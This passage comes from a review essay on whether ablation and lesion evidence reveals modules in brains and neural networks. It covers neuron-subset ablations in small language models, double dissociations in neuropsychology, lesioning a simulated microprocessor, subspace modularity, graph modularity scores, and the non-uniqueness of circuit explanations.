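The evidence for a general rule is limited. The main experiments used a single task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress truth-related words, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere. They also checked the circuit for completing names, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. The rescaling step explained at most 4.5% of the repair they examined, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's study, which is another reason to expect the balance of causes to vary between tasks.

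### Twelve neurons and every subset of them

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how far the choice of value can change what a group of neurons seems to do. This single-author preprint responds to a demonstration in which the company Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons from a language model. The model had correctly answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. Without those neurons, it answered "Simba", the hero, while removing 18 random neurons left "Scar" as the likely answer. Yavuz asked how much such a result establishes about a group of neurons, but did not test the ones Goodfire removed.

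In the first study, a small model answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal mattered most and set them to zero. The margin, which is the right answer's score minus the wrong one's, fell by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. The selected neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to the effect of the group. Zeroing the group also had a similar effect on rephrased questions and on ten new ones, where the margin fell by 24%. By the usual standards, these neurons seem to form a group that helps the model recall capitals.

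Yavuz then gave the same neurons the values they have on other capital questions, and the margin hardly moved. Their activity was nearly the same on every question, typically differing by about 0.12 from an average with a usual magnitude of about 2.5. Setting them to zero removed a steady signal that the model relies on, but there was no sign that this signal carried information about Paris in particular. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, if a neuron has the values 2.6 and 2.5 on two inputs, setting it to zero is a dose of −51. Like the heart in the memory task, the group seems to be needed for every answer but not to determine which answer the model gives.

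The second study used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. A model has to get from the film to Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 of these questions and, for each of three models, kept the ones it could answer, which left 11 for Qwen3-1.7B, 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 10 for Gemma-3-1B. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they have when the model answers only the first step.

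This made the models prefer the intermediate answer on 10 of 11, 10 of 11 and 8 of 10 questions. Random neurons never had this effect. Unlike the group in the first study, the chosen groups had much less effect on other questions, so they seem tied to their own question, though perhaps not to the intermediate answer specifically. Giving the groups values from an unrelated two-step question also cut the margin by about 85 to 92%, so much of the effect may come from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying "Simba".

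A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested all of them. The smallest subset that changed the model's preference typically had about four neurons in Qwen and two in Llama and Gemma, though some questions needed as many as eight. Some questions had two subsets with no neurons in common that each changed the preference alone. In Qwen, this happened on 3 of the 10 questions where the whole group had changed the preference, compared with 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

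Those disjoint subsets may only reflect how close the model was to changing its answer, rather than separate modules that do the same job. Suppose 12 neurons each lower the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four of them will reverse the preference, and the 12 contain three separate groups of four. If the margin is 6.5, the neurons have the same effects as before, but it takes seven to reverse the preference, and any two groups of seven must overlap.

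Yavuz's results fit this explanation. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some results, so the comparison is only suggestive. The study also used small models and changed activity only at the last position in the prompt. It examined just 12 preselected neurons per question, so it can't rule out alternatives elsewhere in the network, even for questions where all the successful subsets overlapped.

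## What selective damage shows about modules

Neuropsychologists drew conclusions from brain damage long before anyone switched off an artificial neuron. They couldn't choose which part of the brain a stroke or injury damaged, so they looked for people who had lost one ability and kept another. Many inferred from these cases that the mind has separate modules for the two abilities.

### KT and WB

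*Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes two well-known patients from research on reading. KT read regular words (like "tint") and made-up words (like "wint") perfectly but managed only 47% of irregular words (like "pint"). WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones, which readers have to sound out from the spelling. KT therefore seems to have kept the rules of pronunciation and lost much of the memory for particular words, and WB seems to have done the reverse.

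This is a double dissociation, a pair of results in which one lesion impairs task A but not B, and another does the reverse. Many researchers took it as evidence for two reading modules, one that looks words up and one that applies rules.

One patient who loses one ability but keeps another is not enough to show that the two depend on separate modules. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. Both activities use the same knee, but running puts more strain on it. A second person who could run but not walk would rule out this explanation.

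Even evidence from two patients can be misleading if the tasks depend on one resource in different ways. Let r be the share of the resource that survives. Suppose everyone scores 100% on the first task if r is at least 0.5 and 0% otherwise, but scores r × 100% on the second task.

| Patient | r | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 100% | 70% |
| B | 0.3 | 0% | 30% |

Damage to a single resource can leave patient A better at the first task than the second, and patient B better at the second than the first. In this example, A still outperforms B on both tasks. As long as having more of the resource never makes anyone worse, damage to it can't produce two patients who each outperform the other on one task. KT and WB look like such a pair, although the comparison is a little rough because WB's 90% covers real words in general, not just irregular ones.

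Ruling out a single resource still leaves several arrangements open. The two modules might work one after the other instead of side by side. Or there might be no separate module for rules, since a neural network trained on both regular and irregular words learns them together. In Bullinaria's reading model, extra training on "dint" improved the network's pronunciation of "tint", extra training on "pint" made it worse, and extra training on "comb" hardly affected it. Because regular words support one another in this way, it takes more damage to lose them. When Bullinaria damaged such networks, they made errors much like KT's but did not develop WB's problem, so WB's case is the one that is hard to explain without a second module.

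The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, who did much to develop this kind of inference, listed several systems without modules that could also produce dissociations. One was a topographic map, such as the map of the visual field at the back of the brain. Two patients could each be blind in the patch where the other sees, although the map has no boundary between the two patches. But in 1988 Shallice still saw no suggestion that two lesions in a properly distributed network could produce a strong double dissociation.

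### Plaut's damaged network

David Plaut offered a case of this kind from deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people may read "forest" as "tree", in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995). Some patients do much worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, while at least one did worse on concrete words.

Plaut used a network, built with Shallice, that pronounced a word by way of its meaning. It had seven groups of units and 13 sets of connections, but only four groups and five sets mattered here. One pathway ran from the letters through an intermediate layer to units representing features of the word's meaning. Another ran from these meaning units to a group of "clean-up" units and back. This loop pulled a roughly correct pattern towards the meaning of a known word.

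Plaut gave concrete words more features than abstract ones. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words therefore made better use of the loop and depended less on the pathway from the letters. Damage to the pathway from the letters mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the loop mainly impaired concrete ones. By standard reasoning, these results would imply a module for each kind of word, but both kinds used both pathways.

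Defenders of the inference can reply that the network did have two parts with different jobs, and that the double dissociation revealed them. Bullinaria thinks Plaut's disagreement with him is mostly about terminology. This is partly fair, because the two sets of connections can be altered separately and so are modules in one of the senses distinguished earlier. The mistake would be to call them the concrete module and the abstract module. Someone who inferred only that the two kinds of word depend on the two parts to different degrees would have been right.

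The reply doesn't cover another of Plaut's results. As Malharin and colleagues report, random damage to either pathway sometimes produced the opposite of the usual deficit. Two patients with the same amount of damage in the same place could therefore show a double dissociation. Plaut concluded that studies of single patients need more caution.

Malharin and colleagues looked for the same effect in a simpler network, with 51 units for letters, 113 for features of meaning and nothing in between. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each to simulate 100 patients, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Cutting connections from letters to meanings usually impaired abstract words more, but at every level of damage some simulated patients did worse on concrete words. Cutting connections among the meaning units impaired concrete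 words almost exclusively, which suggests some division of labour even in this simple network.

However, they counted an impairment as disproportionate whenever errors were larger for one kind of word, without requiring a minimum gap. Almost any noisy system would pass this test. A pair like KT and WB, with gaps of 50 points or more, would be much harder to produce.

In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and argued that these were just the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose that damage affects two tasks equally on average, but that the difference between a patient's scores varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. Among 1,000 patients, about 23 will be at least 20 points better at the first task, and another 23 at least 20 points better at the second. A researcher who reports only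 the most striking cases will find some at each end. But a gap as large as KT's 53 points would turn up less than once in ten million patients. If the standard deviation were 25 points, it would turn up about once in 60. How plausible chance is as an explanation therefore depends on how much the effects of damage vary, which a study of two patients can't establish.

Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued in 1995 that fully distributed networks produce only single dissociations if they are large enough that no single neuron acts as a module. Bullinaria later qualified this claim. Damage spread across a whole network without modules can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones, because frequent practice protects a word much as regularity does. Researchers who choose their word lists carelessly could mistake this for evidence of two modules.

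Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) replied to the worry that damage reveals little about systems with blurred boundaries. They described network models of two parts of the spelling process whose internal boundaries are blurred, and held that evidence from patients would still be informative about them. Chater takes a similar position. He denies that double dissociation can, as an abstract principle, reliably uncover the structure of the mind, but he points out that WB's kind of deficit challenges some network models of reading. This approach seems right. A double dissociation supports separate modules to the extent that it would be surprising without them, and researchers can often find out how surprising it would be by damaging a model that lacks them.

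### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Researchers can check the conclusions they would draw from damage by studying a machine whose design is fully known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that is nearly identical to the one in the Atari games console. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disrupted its 3,510 transistors one at a time, forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

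| Effect of disrupting one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| Stops all three games | 1,560 |
| Stops two games | 200 |
| Stops one game | 186 |
| Stops none | about 1,565 |

About one transistor in 19 therefore seems to be specific to a single game. A transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong and another whose loss stops only Space Invaders would form a clean double dissociation by the standards of neuropsychology. Yet Jonas and Kording call the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor grossly misleading. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, and engineers designed them without any of these games in mind.

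This pattern could arise if a transistor is needed for one particular instruction, and only Donkey Kong uses that instruction before its first picture appears. Disrupting the transistor would then stop Donkey Kong and spare the other two games. It would also stop any fourth game that used the instruction that early, and it might stop Space Invaders a minute later. The experiment correctly identifies what each game needs in order to start, but it doesn't show that a transistor Donkey Kong needs is specifically for Donkey Kong.

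Unlike Plaut's network, the chip has modules that nobody disputes, such as registers that store numbers, a unit that does arithmetic and a decoder that interprets instructions. The lesions didn't reveal these modules because each of the three games uses most of them, so the differences between the games don't match the divisions between the modules. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They doubt that anyone can isolate one operation in a brain, where even a simple laboratory task involves attention, perception and movement.

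When the tasks do match the modules, researchers can find the modules by studying damage. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes an imaginary neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers with hammer damage and picks out the few with a specific display fault. The damage in these computers overlaps at the video card, and she correctly concludes that the display depends on it. She still doesn't know how the card produces a picture, and Jonas and Kording likewise regard a map of functions as only a first step towards understanding.

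Jonas and Kording also tested a more common kind of evidence, that a part's activity follows something of interest. A few transistors switched on and off at rates that varied strongly with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. None of the five they displayed had a direct role in setting that brightness. A neuroscientist who recorded such activity in a brain might well have reported finding cells for brightness.

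### Networks trained on many tasks

Researchers who study artificial networks have used both kinds of evidence. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) looked for functional modules by learning masks that switch individual weights off. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on many simple tasks from neuroscience and measured how much each neuron's activity varied during each task. In some networks, the neurons fell into clusters that served different tasks. Yang and colleagues concluded that the networks without such clusters lacked this modular structure. Driscoll and colleagues (2024) suggested that such networks do have functional structure, but that it doesn't line up with single neurons.

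Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested this suggestion by selective damage. They trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks, using two activation functions. With softplus, a neuron's output is always positive and has no upper limit, while tanh keeps it between −1 and 1. Both kinds of network got more than 95% of trials right on every task.

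Their main comparison was between two tasks with nothing obvious in common. In one, the network had to point in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and in the other it had to report which of two stimuli was stronger. For each neuron, they calculated Yang and colleagues' measure of specialisation:

specialisation = (variance in task A − variance in task B) / (variance in task A + variance in task B)

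A neuron whose activity varies three times as much in task A as in task B scores 0.5, and one that varies equally in both scores 0. In the softplus network, 74% of neurons scored above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with 30% in the tanh network. By the usual standard, then, the softplus network is modular and the tanh network is not.

### Dividing activity instead of neurons

A small example shows why that standard might miss something. Suppose that a network uses the number a for one task and the number b for another, and that two neurons carry both:

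neuron 1 = a + b

neuron 2 = a − b

In one simple example, one task uses a quantity a, another uses b, and two neurons have activities a + b and a − b. Silencing either neuron harms both tasks. But the average of the two neurons is a, and half the difference between them is b, so subtracting the average from both removes a and leaves b intact. The two tasks occupy separate subspaces, which are sets of directions in the network's activity, and each direction here is spread over both neurons. Because the two directions are at right angles, rotating the axes is enough to separate them.

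Now suppose the neurons are arranged like this:

neuron 1 = a + b

neuron 2 = b

The directions for a and b are now 45 degrees apart. If we rotate the axes to line up with b and remove everything along that direction, we also remove part of a. Subtracting neuron 2's value from both neurons removes b and leaves a intact, but that requires a more general linear map, which can stretch and skew the axes as well as rotate them.

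Saha and colleagues looked for divisions at each of these levels. Regrouping neurons is the strictest, rotation allows more, and a general linear map allows the most. At each level they removed one subspace at every step while the network worked, then did the same with the other. They scored the result like this:

index = smaller of the two intended losses of accuracy − larger of the two unintended losses

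If this comes out negative, they record it as zero. The table shows the results for the two unrelated tasks.

| Way of dividing the activity | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

These numbers are more impressive than they look, because the index can't easily get close to 1. An answer counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so a network that pointed at random would be right a fifth of the time. Damage that reduced performance on one task to chance and left the other intact would score a little under 0.8. The softplus network comes close to that score, and the tanh network gets more than halfway there.

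In the tanh network, a search for better sets of neurons than the specialisation scores suggested raised the index only to 0.08. This makes the contrast with 0.37 and 0.47 more convincing, since the failure at the neuron level wasn't just due to a poor choice of neurons. But a low score may mean that the search missed a good division. In the softplus network, the best possible score for a general linear map is at least 0.73, because it can do anything a rotation can, yet the search found only 0.70.

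The result also reverses the usual worry about patients. Strokes destroy neurons, but a subspace can be spread over all the neurons in a region. If some region of the brain were organised like the tanh network, no stroke inside it could knock out one of these tasks and spare the other, even though removing a direction of activity could. The absence of a double dissociation would then be poor evidence against modules of this kind.

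### Whether the method made the separation

Saha and colleagues trained each map so that its two subspaces would each contain enough information for a different task. Every 100 rounds of training, they also estimated how selective the damage would be, and they kept the version with the best estimate. Both the training and the selection therefore favour double dissociations.

A division found by searching can still be real. The final test used 500 new trials per task, with the whole network running. If removing a subspace ruins performance on one task in those trials and spares the other, the network does depend on that subspace in that way. The more serious worry is that a general linear map is flexible enough to find such a subspace in any network, in which case finding one is little evidence of how this network is organised.

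Most of their direct checks on this come from a different experiment, based on a task that Mante and colleagues introduced in 2013. A network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour together, and a signal tells it which to report. Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks on it. Sets of neurons and rotations gave an index near zero, but general linear maps gave clear double dissociations:

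| Part removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Everything else | 72% | 72% |

There are only two possible answers, so removing the motion subspace reduced the network to guessing about motion.

For each of the ten networks, they also tried 100 random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts as the trained map but in random directions. The average index was 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the trained maps. When they retrained the maps after shuffling the correct answers, the average was 0.010. No random or shuffled map scored as high as the trained map for the same network.

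The random maps are a weak comparison. The dissociation was already clear with subspaces of 15 out of 256 dimensions, and removing a random subspace that small, about 6% of the dimensions, would probably do little to any network, modular or not. The shuffled answers are a better check, because they show that the training doesn't produce a dissociation from meaningless labels. But nothing in training on shuffled answers favors directions that matter to either task. Neither check shows what a map trained on the correct answers would find in a network that used the same machinery for both tasks.

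The closest thing to that test comes from the networks with 11 tasks, where Saha and colleagues also tried pairs of overlapping tasks. In one pair, the network compared two stimuli with or without a delay between them. In another, it compared two stimuli with or without a second set of stimuli to ignore. Even with the most favourable settings, the index never rose above 0.052 for either pair. If the method created false dissociations, it should have created some here.

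These pairs are fairly easy cases, though. Anything that ruins the plain comparison will also ruin the comparison with a delay, so no valid method could find a double dissociation there. A harder test would use two unrelated tasks in a network known to run both on the same machinery, but Saha and colleagues didn't include one. They also ran the random and shuffled checks only on the motion and colour networks, not on the tanh network that produced the figures of 0.37 and 0.47.

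Together, the controls make it unlikely that noise or flexibility alone produced the separation. They are good evidence that these tanh networks can suffer selective damage that no set of neurons would reveal. They don't establish whether nearly every network that learns two unrelated tasks would pass the same test. If so, subspace modules would still be real, but they would be a common result of learning unrelated tasks, and we would learn little about any particular network by finding them.

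The last row of the table also limits what "modular" can mean here, because removing everything outside the two subspaces lowered the networks' performance on both tasks by about 15 points. The two tasks therefore share some machinery as well as having some of their own. The index can't show this sharing because it measures only the effect of removing one of the two chosen subspaces. The fruit fly's gap gene modules overlapped in a similar way.

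### Pictures and sentences

Saha and colleagues extended the approach to vision and language models, but their main results there come from a different kind of evidence, retrieval. They took one item and checked which other items lay closest to it in a given subspace. They did not remove anything from a working model to see what it could no longer do, although their abstract describes content and style, and syntax and semantics, as dissociating when subspaces are ablated.

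The experiments on vision models used photographs redrawn in the styles of paintings. The test set combined 100 scenes with 100 styles, so every picture shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99. For Swin-Base, an image-recognition transformer, the comparison used each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. When the subspaces could be formed only by regrouping neurons, neighbours in the style subspace were just 1.1 times as likely to share the picture's style as neighbours in the content subspace. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with a general linear map. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most of the other vision models showed a similar progression, but in the ResNet family, an older design, even general linear maps separated content from style poorly.

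The language results were similar. Saha and colleagues trained maps to place sentences with the same meaning together in one subspace and sentences with the same grammatical structure together in another. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, the semantic subspace was about 6% as good as the syntactic one at finding the closest structural match. The separation was weaker in the other direction, with the syntactic subspace about a third as good as the semantic one at finding a paraphrase.

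The researchers also ran controls for vision. When they randomly shuffled the labels for content and style, the ratios stayed close to 1. They also trained a map to separate the content of handwritten digits from the category of digit. As expected, the method failed, because the exact content determines the category. So the maps don't simply impose whatever division the researchers ask for.

Saha and colleagues also found some support outside the models by using each subspace to predict brain scans of people looking at pictures. The style subspace did better for early visual areas, which respond to features such as texture, and the content subspace did better for later areas involved in recognising objects. They hadn't used brain data to train the maps, so this is a partly independent check of the kind Wimsatt recommended. However, many properties that separate simple features from objects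 might produce the same pattern.

None of this establishes that the models use the two subspaces separately. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion fairly well and another, nearly at right angles, that did the same for colour. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The information could be read from these directions, as the screen's brightness could be read from the transistors' switching, but the networks didn't depend on either direction to answer. The same might be true of the subspaces for content and style. Removing the content subspace would settle this, as Saha and colleagues note, by showing whether a model stops recognising objects but can still judge textures.

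## Whether one division of a network is uniquely right

Saha and colleagues searched for subspaces that separate two tasks and found them in some networks. Even if that separation is real, another search might have found a different division that works just as well. To find out whether one exists, researchers have to state what they want to explain and the standard a division must meet, then count the divisions that meet it.

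### Scoring the divisions of a graph

Graphs are the easiest place to try this. A graph is just a set of nodes with links between them, so nobody has to argue about what interacts with what. Many programs that divide graphs into dense clusters look for the division with the highest modularity score, or Q:

Q = sum over all groups of [L/m − (d/2m)²]

Here m is the number of links in the whole graph, L is the number of links inside a group, and d is the number of link ends attached to the group's nodes. L/m is the share of all links that fall inside the group. The squared term is roughly the share that would fall inside it if someone cut every link in half and rejoined the halves at random.

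Suppose a single link joins two triangles, for seven links in all. If each triangle is a group, then L is 3 and d is 7 for both, and Q is 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²], or 0.357. Moving one of the two bridging nodes into the other group lowers Q to 0.122, so the division that common sense suggests has the higher Q.

Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, showed that maximising modularity (Q) can fail to find obvious groups. One of their examples is a ring of 30 five-node cliques (sets of nodes that all link to one another), with one link joining each clique to the next. Treating each clique as a group gives a Q of 0.876, but merging neighbouring cliques in pairs gives a higher Q of 0.888.

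The reason is that merging two groups with one link between them raises Q whenever

d₁ × d₂ < 2m

where d₁ and d₂ count the link ends in each group. Each clique has 22 link ends, so the left side is 484. The right side depends on the size of the whole graph, and with 30 cliques it is 660.

| Cliques in the ring | Q with cliques separate | Q with neighbours paired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.809 | 0.755 |
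| 20 | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| 30 | 0.876 | 0.888 |
| 60 | 0.892 | 0.921 |

So the best boundary between two cliques depends on how many cliques are on the far side of the ring. In Simon's building, this would be like counting two rooms as one because someone had added a wing at the other end.

Researchers often address this by multiplying the squared term by a number they choose. With a multiplier of 2, separate cliques score higher than pairs in the ring of 30, but pairs score higher again once the ring has more than 44 cliques. Unless a researcher already knows that the cliques are the right groups, she may have little reason to choose 2 over 1.

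### Many divisions with nearly the same score

The two ways to pair off all 30 cliques with their neighbours both score 0.888, though they have no group in common. Another 225 divisions, which leave two cliques unpaired, score within 0.001 of these, and 4,200 more score within 0.002. A program that reports only the best division it finds will return one of them without indicating that there were others.

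Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2010), in *Performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, found that the number of divisions with high modularity scores usually grows exponentially with the size of the network, and that often no division is clearly the best. In three real metabolic networks, the high-scoring divisions differed in which substances they placed in the largest modules, although they shared some other properties.

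All these high-scoring divisions of the ring keep each clique whole and differ only in which cliques they merge, so near-ties don't mean that any division will do. Someone who compared many of them would discover the cliques, which the single best division hides.

Researchers could choose among high-scoring divisions more easily if they could check them against a known right answer. For real networks, they often use a recorded fact about the nodes as that answer. In a standard example, they test whether a program can use a record of friendships in a university karate club to recover how the club split in two after a dispute. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2017), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, object that the split is only one fact about the club. A common statistical model fits the friendships better when it divides the members into a few well-connected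 leaders and their followers than when it divides them along the split. They also prove that no method can always recover the groups that generated a network, because different groups can generate the same links.

A program that divides the club into leaders and followers has therefore not made a mistake, even though it fails the standard test. A pluralist can easily accept this because the two divisions help answer different questions, but it is harder to accept several divisions for the same question.

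### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Graph scores use only the pattern of links. In a trained neural network, researchers also know what the whole system does and can intervene on its parts, which might rule out more explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search almost completely.

They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the stated criteria. To keep the comparison fair, they fixed the behaviour to be explained and the kind of explanation they wanted. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

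Some researchers first look for a circuit that reproduces a behaviour, then work out what its neurons compute. Others start with a candidate algorithm and look for where the network might hold its intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues tried both and found that neither gave a unique answer.

| What could vary | Result in the XOR network |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly |
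| The interpretation of a circuit | 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | Both candidates that they tried matched the network perfectly |
| The location of an algorithm | 159 perfect mappings across the two candidates |

The circuits and their interpretations alone give 45,543 combinations.

The disagreement may be smaller than these totals suggest. Suppose a network needs two neurons to compute XOR and has a spare copy of each, and that extra copies do no harm. Any circuit with at least one copy of each neuron works, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 perfect circuits. With three copies of each neuron, there are 49. All of them do the same calculation, and most people would describe them as one mechanism with spares. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they locate the same algorithm.

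Some of the interpretations may also arise because the search described every neuron as a logic gate that is either on or off. Suppose a network has two identical neurons that each add up the inputs, so their activity is 0, 1 or 2. Such a neuron computes OR if we count 1 and 2 as on, and AND if we count only 2 as on. XOR is true when OR is true and AND is false, so we could explain XOR by calling the left neuron OR and the right one AND, or the reverse. Both accounts fit the activity on every input. A search for on-off features can't produce the natural description, which is that both neurons count inputs.

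An intervention would reveal the problem. Suppose the later layers average the two neurons and answer 1 when the average is 1. If we set the left neuron to 0 and the right one to 2, the network answers 1, but it should answer 0 if the left neuron is OR and the right one is AND. Reversing the two values refutes the opposite labelling in the same way. Two accounts that fit the network's ordinary activity equally well can therefore imply different results when someone changes that activity.

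However, the 159 mappings had already passed a test based on interventions. Méloux and colleagues also found that widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

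Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates. This is some reason to hope that networks that perform more tasks have fewer alternatives. But the last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in its earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

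### Matching a network to an algorithm

The test that the 159 mappings passed comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the theory with an algorithm that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, then outputs 1 if those two results are the same.

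They also describe a neural network with eight hidden neurons that gives the same answers. Two of the neurons have zero activity when the first two inputs match, and one of them becomes active when the inputs differ, so together the two neurons can represent the algorithm's first comparison.

Patching can test this claim. On the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, both pairs match and the answer is 1. A researcher then sets those two neurons to the activity they have when the first two inputs are 1 and 0. In the algorithm, this changes the first comparison to "different" and leaves the second as "same", so the answer should change to 0, and the network's answer does. The algorithm passes the test if its answer matches the network's after every such swap. Researchers often report the share of swaps on which the answers match as interchange intervention accuracy.

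This test is more demanding than comparing final answers, but it doesn't always determine a single set of parts. Geiger and colleagues describe a second algorithm that stores the first comparison and the final answer, but not the second comparison. Checking whether the two stored values match recovers the second comparison. The two algorithms therefore contain the same information, and every statement about one can be translated into a statement about the other.

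The two algorithms differ in which changes count as changes to one thing. In the original, altering the first comparison alone changes the answer. The other stores the answer separately, so altering the first comparison alone leaves the answer unchanged. In the original's terms, this alteration changes both comparisons at once. Hausman and Woodward's requirement that someone could alter one part alone therefore gives different boundaries depending on which changes we treat as basic. In an electronic device, the wiring may determine which changes are basic. This is harder to determine in one layer of a neural network, where a researcher can change any combination of neurons about as easily as a single one.

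We also have to decide which translations between network and algorithm to allow. Philosophers have worried for decades that if we may match a system's states to a program's states however we like, nearly anything will count as running nearly any program. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for neural networks. Researchers usually look for an algorithm's variables in linear subspaces, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. If the translation can be any reversible function of a layer's activity, under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

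One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activity in the network. A flexible enough translation can then identify the input from the activity and compute the algorithm's intermediate value itself. After a swap, it can select activity that makes the rest of the network produce the required answer. The translation is then performing the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

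Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They used the earlier task of completing a sentence with the right name on untrained language models with random weights. With flexible translations, interchange accuracy reached 100%. They also found near-perfect matches in small trained models that can't do the task.

Requiring translations to be linear avoids the proof, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are stored differently. Researchers who keep the requirement may therefore miss real structure, but without it they can match a network to almost anything. Sutter and colleagues also found that a perfect match needed simpler translations as training progressed, so the simplicity of the translation may be informative even when a perfect score isn't. If we added the translation's description length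 to the explanation's, moving all the computation into the translation would not shorten the total, but there is no agreed way to measure this length or weigh it against accuracy.

### Different circuits for the same copying task

The results from tiny networks don't settle whether language models have the same problem. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words. If each letter stands for a word, the correct continuation of "A B C D … A B C" is "D".

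They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed all four. They drew three sets of words in each of the five conditions and searched for a circuit with each set in five models, which gave 75 circuits. The search program removed connections one by one whenever doing so made little difference to the model's output.

Drawing new words from the same frequency band changed the circuit almost as much as switching to a band of rarer or more common words. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of all the connections that appeared in either, compared with 36.6% for two circuits from different bands. The models had at first seemed to use different circuits for rare and common words, because circuits from different bands overlapped less and, in most of the models, those for rarer words were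 larger.

Makou and colleagues then checked whether the connections found in only one band did anything special for that band. They started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those unique to one band, and measured how much accuracy improved on each band:

transfer = average improvement on the other bands / improvement on the band's own words

A transfer of 100% means the connections help all bands equally, and one near 0% means they help only their own. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the band's own words and by 73.3 points on the others, a transfer of 97%. The lowest transfer in any model was 81%. Exchanging activity between prompts from different bands worked about as well as exchanging it within a band. Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits differ in structure but carry out the same computation.

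In the largest model, the connections present in all five conditions reached only about 12% accuracy by themselves, compared with 88% for a complete circuit. Adding the connections present in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of this gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The core that does the copying therefore consists of connections found in most of the circuits, and some circuits lack parts of it.

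This looks a lot like the spares in the XOR example. Several routes may carry the same information, so a program that removes connections one at a time has to keep one, and a small difference in wording can change which one it keeps. However, the repeated searches show only that the program keeps different connections each time. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that establishing that the model has several independent routes would require disabling multiple circuits in a targeted way.

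A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have detected one, so they trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt told the model whether to copy a word from earlier in the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and that the table relied on feed-forward layers. The same method then found that circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. Transfer between the rules was slightly below zero, so the connections unique to one rule did not help with the other.

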